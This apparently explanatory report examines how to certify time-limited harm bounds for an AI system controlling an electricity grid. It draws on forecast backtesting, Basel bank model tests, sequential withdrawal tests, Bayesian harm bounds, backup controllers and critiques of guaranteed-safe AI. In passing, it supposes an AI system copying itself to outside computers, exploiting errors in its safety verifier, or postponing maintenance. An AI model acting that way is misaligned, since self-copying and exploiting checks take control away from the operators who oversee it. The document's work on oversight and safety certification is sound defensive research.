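The autoregressive process from the scoring examples shows the effect of testing without a margin. Its best possible forecast has a squared-error skill of 0.81ʰ at h steps ahead, which never reaches zero. The table gives the last lead time at which this forecast has at least a 50% chance of passing a 5% test, for different numbers of independent cases.

| Independent cases | Horizon with no margin | Horizon with a margin of 0.05 |
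|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 6 |
| 100 | 10 | 8 |
| 400 | 17 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 13 |

The model is the same in every row. Without a margin, the certified horizon grows by about 11 steps with each tenfold increase in data, without limit, so it mostly measures how much data the auditor has. With a margin of 0.05, more data bring the horizon closer to 14 steps, the last lead time at which the model's true skill is above 0.05.

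Breitung and Knüppel's simulations show the same effect in an autoregressive process whose correlation fades faster. Their regression test found a horizon of at least two steps in 19% of runs with 50 forecasts and in 33% of runs with 100. The ECMWF horizons also lengthened when the researchers used more start dates.

A backtest with one start date every 30 days needs 82 years of data to yield 1,000 cases, so most auditors will certify a horizon much shorter than the true one.

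### How banks test their loss forecasts

A bank's *value-at-risk* is the daily loss that, according to its model, it should exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1%. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out how bank supervisors should check this number. Each quarter, the bank counts the *exceptions*, the days in the past year on which it lost more than its value-at-risk. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions.

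The current version, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, sorts the results into three zones. The supervisor multiplies the model's capital figure by 1.5 in the green zone, by 1.7 rising to 1.92 in the amber zone, and by 2 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also ban the model. The next table follows from probabilities in the committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which assume that days are independent.

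| True rate of exceptions | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the intended rate of exceptions falls in the green zone 44% of the time. The Committee acknowledges that no single cut-off would pass most accurate models and catch most inaccurate ones, which is why it uses three zones.

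The green zone is also not a certificate in the sense used above, because the supervisor starts by assuming that the model is accurate. An auditor who instead required proof that exceptions happen on at most 1% of days could never get it from 250 days of data. Even with no exceptions, the 95% upper bound on their rate is 1.2%. With four exceptions, which is still in the green zone, the bound is 3.6%.

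Two of the rules would carry over well to the grid. First, a day counts as an exception if its result or the model's limit is missing, so a bank cannot lower its count by losing data. Second, banks count exceptions once with their actual results and once with the results they would have had if their positions had not changed overnight or during the day, and the larger count applies. The calculation with unchanged positions separates the model's errors from the effects of the traders' actions, much as the engineers need to separate the world model's errors from the AI system's choices.

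### One-day tests behind ten-day figures

The 1996 Basel rules set banks' capital requirements using estimated losses over ten days, but tested the models on one-day forecasts. The Basel Committee argued that comparing a ten-day forecast with the actual result would probably mean little, because a bank's positions change so much in that time. Supervisors therefore relied on an extrapolation from one day to ten that the backtest did not check.

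An older EU rule, *Use of Internal Models to Calculate Capital Requirements* (2011), let banks scale a shorter forecast up to ten days by the square root of time if they periodically justified doing so. For a one-day forecast, this means multiplying by √10, about 3.16. The scaling is correct if the bank's positions stay fixed and daily results are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and constant variance.

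Suppose instead that each day's result has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous day's, and that the correlation shrinks geometrically as days get further apart. The standard deviation of ten-day losses is then 20% larger than the square-root rule implies, and these losses exceed the "1%" limit 2.6% of the time. In the one-day test, losses would still exceed their limit on only 1% of days. Relying on that test for the ten-day limit would be like testing the grid example's forecasts for tomorrow and then reporting a bound for the next ten days.

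The current standard replaces value-at-risk in the capital calculation with *expected shortfall*, here the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Banks must calculate it directly over ten days, "without scaling from a shorter horizon". They then scale it to as much as 120 days for some kinds of risk, but the backtest still uses one-day forecasts. Banks must also calibrate the model to a period of severe market stress. This calibration and the multiplier leave some room for error, but neither tests the long forecast.

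These rules are not yet in force everywhere. They were due to apply in full in the EU from January 2027, but the European Commission plans to delay them until the end of 2029 unless the Parliament or member governments object, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* describes a temporary multiplier that would offset the effect on banks' capital.

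Banks can avoid the tests by using the *standardised approach*, in which regulators set the formula. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that BMO and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, did so. Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reports that risk managers expect banks to use their own models only slightly more under looser rules based on those in the US.

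### Expiry and withdrawal

A certificate describes one model over one past period, so it needs an expiry date and rules for ending it early. If engineers apply an ordinary 5% test after every new forecast and withdraw the model at the first failure, they will eventually reject even an accurate one. Similarly, an accurate bank model has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone in one year, but a 68% chance of doing so at least once in ten annual checks.

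A *sequential test* stays valid however often the engineers check the results. Suppose the certificate claims that the load leaves its predicted range in at most 1% of 30-day periods. The engineers start a score at 1. After each period, they multiply it by 5 if the load left the range and by 0.95/0.99 if it did not. They withdraw the certificate if the score reaches 20. If the true chance is 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

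The chance of failure must be at most 1% in each new period, whatever happened before, but the periods don't have to be independent. The multipliers 5 and 0.96 suit a true failure rate of 5%. The engineers can use other pairs if they choose them before seeing the outcome and the expected multiplier under the claim is at most 1.

The test is slow when failures are rare. Withdrawal takes about seven years on average if the true failure rate is 5%, and about a year if it is 20%. With daily forecasts and the same failure rates per day, it would take about three months at 5% and two weeks at 20%. Daily checks can therefore give an early warning, but a model that does well one day ahead can still do badly at day 10.

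A long run of good results also makes the test less sensitive to later failures. After five years without a failure, the running score is about 0.08, and two failures in a row would raise it only to 2. The engineers can reset the score to 1 each time they renew the certificate, but every reset brings another 5% chance of a false alarm.

Because outcomes arrive slowly, some changes should suspend the certificate before any failure occurs. These include a new version of the world model or its correction, new equipment on the grid, the loss of an important sensor, and a change in the AI system's behaviour that leads it into states that were rare in the test.

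The engineers also need a fallback. Under the Basel rules, a trading desk must switch from its own model to the standardised approach if it has more than 12 exceptions to the 1% limit in a year, or more than 30 to a 2.5% limit. It can return to its model only when it has met the limits over the previous 12 months and passed a separate test of whether the model captures what drives its profits and losses. The 12-exception limit is lenient, since a desk with a true exception rate of 5% would stay within it in about half of all years.

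For the grid, the fallback could be the human operators or a simpler controller that doesn't depend on the world model. A repaired model should then pass the test on new data. If the engineers keep adjusting it until it passes on the record that exposed the fault, they are again using the same data to select the model and to test it.

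## Using a measured horizon to limit a stated bound on harm

A backtest can show that a model's forecasts score well for 10 days. A bound on harm also requires knowing how much the model's errors could add to the probability of harm over those 10 days. That amount grows with each predicted step, so it limits how far ahead anyone can state a bound, often to fewer steps than the backtest supports.

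### How one-step errors add up

Suppose the model's one-step error is at most e in every state the grid can reach. As before, this error is the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the model's probability and the true probability of any event in the next step.

Imagine the real grid and the model running side by side from the same state, with the AI system following the same policy in both. By a standard result in probability, we can pair their random draws so that the two next states are identical with probability at least 1 − e. While the two histories match, the same is true of the next step, so they match for all h steps with probability at least (1 − e)ʰ. The real grid can suffer a harm that the model's run lacks only if the two have separated. Therefore

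true probability of harm within h steps ≤ model's figure + 1 − (1 − e)ʰ ≤ model's figure + he

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple version of this in a footnote. If a policy provably meets its specification in a model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step, it meets the specification in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the limit is 1% and the verifier calculates a risk of 0.2%, which we hold fixed for simplicity. Model error can then add at most 0.8 percentage points. If e is 0.0001, the bound holds for 80 steps. If e is 0.005, it holds for only one step, because a second would bring the total to 1.2%. In practice, the verifier's calculated risk also grows with time. If it starts at zero and rises by 0.005 percentage points per step, the bound holds for 66 steps instead of 80 when e is 0.0001.

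The formula measures time in steps, so 80 steps cover almost three months if each step is a day, but little more than three days if each is an hour. Shorter steps therefore help only if the error per step shrinks at least in proportion.

Errors often cancel or concern things that don't affect the hospital, so the true risk is usually below the formula's limit. But in the worst case, the errors can add up to almost exactly h × e. This happens if the model puts the chance of harm at zero and the real chance is e at every step.

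### Why skill, spread and coverage do not supply e

Suppose the model's forecast of tomorrow's load is a normal distribution with the right spread, but its mean is off by a tenth of a standard deviation. This raises the expected CRPS by only 0.5%, which most forecasters would ignore, but it makes e 4%, five times the whole margin of 0.8%. To reduce e to 0.01%, the mean must be within 0.00025 standard deviations of the true value, and estimating an average that precisely takes about 16 million independent days of data.

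Errors about rare events can be even harder to detect from average skill. The model that assigned zero probability to random faults had an e of at least 0.001, which allows only 8 steps, but its CRPS was just 0.00001 worse.

Ensemble spread can't be used as e because it leaves out the errors that all members share. Coverage concerns only one event, whether the outcome falls inside the predicted set, while e has to limit the error for every event. All three measures are averages over past cases, but the derivation above needs e to hold in every state. An average of e over the states that the AI system will visit would be enough, but getting it from the human operators' records requires a limit on the density ratio.

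For a continuous quantity, no amount of data can limit e without further assumptions. Suppose the real load always takes one of a trillion closely spaced values. A smooth model distribution gives those exact values a total probability of zero, so e is 1, its largest possible value. A thousand observations would still look like draws from the smooth distribution. To estimate e, engineers must either assume that the real distribution is smooth or sort the outcomes into a few categories. They must also assume that the test cases represent the states the AI system will visit and that conditions won't change.

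### Fewer variables, and ranges instead of probabilities

Sorting outcomes into categories is a form of abstraction. The model might record only whether the hospital's line is safe, near its limit or overloaded. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model can be easier to verify but may predict less accurately.

One category covers many real states, so the model's estimate can be wrong for some of them. Suppose a line near its limit has a 5% chance of an overload in the next hour if a neighbouring line is out of service, and no chance otherwise. The neighbouring line is out 2% of the time. A model whose only input is "near the limit" gives a 0.1% chance, which is right on average. But when the neighbouring line is out, that estimate is 4.9 percentage points too low, six times the margin. The engineers can add the neighbouring line's status to the model or have the model give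 a range of 0 to 5%.

Such a range is an example of what Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls a sound overapproximation. The model's predictions must be true but don't have to be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

Ranges also let engineers count the model's errors. Suppose the model gives a range for the next hour's load, and the verifier assumes the most dangerous load in that range at every step. The load forecast can then cause an error only if the real load falls outside the range, which is called a *miss*. If at most a share ε of steps are misses, they add at most hε to the probability of harm. Engineers can see misses in the record, unlike total variation distance. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent tests without a miss show with 95% confidence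 that ε is at most 0.0001.

The disadvantage is that the verifier has to add together the worst cases for every hour. If hourly changes in load are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1 unit, a range that misses once in 10,000 hours extends 3.9 units either way. After 10 hours the verifier has to allow for a rise of 39 units, although the actual load would typically have moved by about 3. A line with 40 units of spare capacity would pass for 10 hours and fail at 11, when an overload is still practically impossible.

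Many useful abstractions come with no error limit. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its developers approximated the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody has certified how far it can be wrong.

### Checking the harm forecasts directly

Engineers could avoid estimating e by checking the harm forecasts directly. They would collect the 30-day periods for which the model gave a risk of about 0.2% and count how many ended in a power cut. This test doesn't depend on any assumption about how errors accumulate. It also catches errors caused by important omissions from the recorded state, which a one-step test can miss.

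As before, showing that the risk is below 1% takes 300 periods without a power cut, or 9,000 days. The one-step test needs as much data. To keep the chance of a miss over 30 daily steps below 1%, the engineers must show that misses happen on at most 1 day in 3,000, which takes 9,000 tests.

The one-step test saves time only because engineers can run one-day tests in parallel on a test rig and choose dangerous starting states. They can also reuse the results for any policy that stays within the tested states, whereas they have to repeat a direct test when the policy changes.

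### Bayesian bounds on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider many possible theories of the world, rather than measuring one model's error, and act on the most pessimistic theory that the data still support.

They compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could miss a danger that only that member predicts. But if every member puts an action's chance of causing harm below 1%, the true chance is below 1%.

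In practice, some theories fit the data better than others. Each theory starts with a *prior* probability, and Bayes' rule updates it to a *posterior* as data arrive. The main result works as follows:

1. Rank the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it.
3. Use the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives.

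If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this figure is at least as high as the true probability at every time and for every action considered. This holds because the true theory's posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior, so the true theory probably stays in the set, even if the data are not independent.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with 10 arms. The machine "explodes" if a reward exceeds a threshold, and each episode lasts at most 25 steps. There were 1,024 equally likely descriptions of the rewards, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the method rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but rewards were low. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. When an action had a true 50% chance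 of causing an explosion, the method usually underestimated that chance if α was large.

The experiment also shows why a limit on each action doesn't limit the risk of an episode. A rule that used the true theory and allowed actions with up to a 10% risk still led to many explosions. Twenty-five actions at 10% each give a 93% chance of an explosion. Keeping the risk of the whole episode below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action.

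If "harm" is defined as a power cut within 30 days, the theorem needs no measured horizon, but it still assumes that one of the theories is correct about everything that affects those 30 days. If none is, even the most pessimistic theory may understate the risk. Bengio and colleagues list this requirement as an open problem, along with the errors of any neural network that approximates the posterior. An AI system might also learn to exploit those errors. A backtest is still needed to measure how far ahead the pessimistic theory's forecasts remain reliable.

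### What to do past the horizon

The simplest rule is to state no bound beyond the measured horizon. The engineers would certify "under 1% within 10 days" and nothing from day 11 onwards. If someone insisted on a 30-day bound, the verifier would have to treat harm in the last 20 days as certain, so the bound would be 100%. This rule prevents false claims, but it doesn't protect the hospital if the AI system keeps running after day 10.

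A second rule is to use a base rate for the remaining days. Suppose the human operators' records show no power cut at the hospital in 25 years. If those days were independent, the daily risk would be below 0.033% with 95% confidence, and 20 days would add at most 0.66 percentage points. With a verifier's figure of 0.2% for the first 10 days and an e of 0.0001, the total for 30 days is 0.96%, just under the limit. If the engineers also know e only with 95% confidence, their confidence in the total may be as low as 90%.

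This calculation is valid only if days 11 to 30 resemble the days in the records. They won't if the AI system still controls the grid. Even if the operators take over on day 10, the AI system may have postponed maintenance before then. New equipment or growing demand could also make the old rate too low.

The third rule is to require a safe stop within the horizon. Stopping can itself be dangerous, and Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. They recommend a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. If the grid operators need two days to take over, the AI system has to begin the handover by day 8.

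Ammann describes a design of this kind called *black-box simplex*, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. A verifier checks only that the system stays in states from which the cautious controller can recover, not that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. It checks at least two steps ahead, and if the second step would take the system out of those states, the cautious controller takes over after the first. Ammann concludes that guarantees over short periods can still be very useful.

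This reduces how far ahead the advanced controller's world model has to predict. But a state counts as recoverable only if the cautious controller can keep the grid safe from there, so the long-range claim now depends on that controller. If the backup is the human operators, the evidence for that claim is again their base rate.

The risks from short periods also add up. If the engineers renew a 10-day deployment 36 times in a year and each period has a 1% risk, the yearly risk can reach 30%. To keep the yearly risk below 1%, they would have to limit the risk in each period to about 0.03%.

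#### Delayed and irreversible harm

A safe stop does little against harm that begins within the horizon and appears after it. In the earlier reservoir example, half of all drops to the warning level led to an overload 30 days later. If the AI system drains the reservoir to that level on day 5, any resulting overload would come on day 35. A 10-day bound doesn't include that overload, and handing over on day 10 may not prevent it.

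The engineers can address this by counting the drop itself as a violation, since the drop happens within the horizon. This is cautious, because half of the drops are harmless. It works only for causes the engineers know about. If the AI system wears out a transformer in a way that nobody measures, every 10-day check could pass until the transformer fails.

For irreversible harm, the critical moment is when the backup can no longer prevent it. If a cascade of line failures takes five minutes and handing control to the backup takes an hour, detecting the first failure is too late. The bound therefore has to cover the chance of entering any state from which such a cascade could start. After some actions, recovery is impossible. If an AI system copies itself to outside computers, shutting down the original doesn't remove the copies, so the safeguard has to block the action before it happens.

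### Can a measured premise support a proof?

With these pieces, the engineers can prove that if actual outcomes fall outside the model's predicted ranges rarely enough, the probability of harm is below 1%. They can support that condition only with a statistical test, and researchers disagree about how much the resulting guarantee is worth.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Ammann adds that critics present a false choice between complete certainty and estimates with no guarantee. A proof can establish a probability, and its premises can include uncertainty.

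Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules. He doubts that, even with such rules, software could get models and starting data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. One critic who replied to Ammann called the idea of useful sound overapproximations "risible". He supports monitoring AI systems for anomalies, but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they already had a guarantee. Another critic asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including a set of possible human behaviours in the model and checking the specification against each one. The set could easily be so broad that no useful plan passes.

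Ammann proposes to rule out dangerous viruses by checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, though this would also reject some helpful gene therapies. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says a proposal for biological verification would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defends the narrower claim that a DNA synthesis machine could provably refuse any sequence that is not on an approved list. That proof doesn't require predicting what a sequence does in the body, because a human safety board has already judged the sequences on the list.

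The size of the remaining risk depends on which premise is in doubt. Suppose the engineers have 95% confidence in the miss rate, and treat this loosely as a 5% chance that the premise is false. If it is false, the proof gives no protection, so the total risk could be almost 6% instead of 1%. More data can remove most of this added risk, since raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% takes only about three times as many tests without a miss.

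More data from the same source can't settle doubts about whether the tests still represent the grid. If the engineers think there is a 2% chance that conditions have changed in a way the tests didn't cover, the total risk could be almost 3%, however many old records they add. The critics are right that a proof can't make its premises more certain. But unlike testing, the proof covers every combination of loads and failures that the model allows, including ones nobody has tried.

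Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI system can correct its plan as it goes and needs to predict only the path it chooses, whereas the verifier has to limit the errors on every path the system might take.

Both sides agree that the method suits some domains better than others. In a reply to Dickson, Omohundro accepts most of Dickson's specific points but reaches a different conclusion. Ammann says the approach suits well-understood domains without chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids, but not chatbots. In his original plan for the British programme, Dalrymple likewise sought applications that are "predictable in principle" and not overly sensitive to their starting conditions. Weather is chaotic and drives much of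 a grid's demand, so a grid may meet this condition over 10 days but not over 30.

The programme has since moved towards problems where prediction matters less. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple explains that he stopped the planned machine-learning work because ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected. He named a formally verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration. ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware.

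A program's code largely determines what it does next, so a proof about software needs much less forecasting than a proof about a grid. Dalrymple gave other reasons for the change of direction, so it isn't evidence that the critics were right. But it will probably delay evidence on long-range harm bounds for physical systems. Version 2.0 of the programme's thesis still includes such systems as later applications, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup certified together. It also acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check.

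### A model certificate

A certificate for the grid could state its premises alongside its conclusion. In this example, the world model gives a range for each day's loads and assigns probabilities to equipment failures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Named versions of the AI system, world model, output correction, verifier and backup procedure |
| Quantity | Probability that the hospital loses power, the reservoir falls to its warning level, or the grid enters a state from which the operators can't recover |
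| Bound | At most 1% per deployment: 0.2% from the verifier, plus 10 daily steps at 0.08% each |
| Horizon | 10 days, including a two-day handover that starts by day 8 |
| Evidence | 3,750 independent one-day tests under the AI system's policy, with no load outside its range; a separate backtest that certified the load forecasts to day 10 |
| Confidence | 95% that the daily miss rate is at most 0.08% |
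| Assumptions | Tests represent the states the system will visit; equipment fails no more often than the model assumes; sensors report correctly; the listed precursors cover all serious delayed harm |
| Past the horizon | No bound; human operators in control |
| Number of uses | At most five deployments, with a total risk of at most 5% |
| Expiry | After 12 months or five deployments; immediately after a change to any named version, new grid equipment, the loss of a key sensor or a failed monitoring test |

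The horizon in a certificate like this should be the shortest of three times: the lead time the backtest certified, the number of steps the error margin allows, and the time within which the backup can still take over safely. Although the bound uses one-day tests, the backtest is still needed because it can reveal errors that build up over several days when the recorded state leaves something out.

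Ten years of daily records would supply far fewer than 3,750 independent tests, so the engineers would have to get many of them from a test rig or from similar grids. If they could run only 1,000 independent tests, the limit on the daily miss rate would rise to 0.3%. The same 1% bound would then hold for two days, even if the load forecasts beat climatology for ten days.
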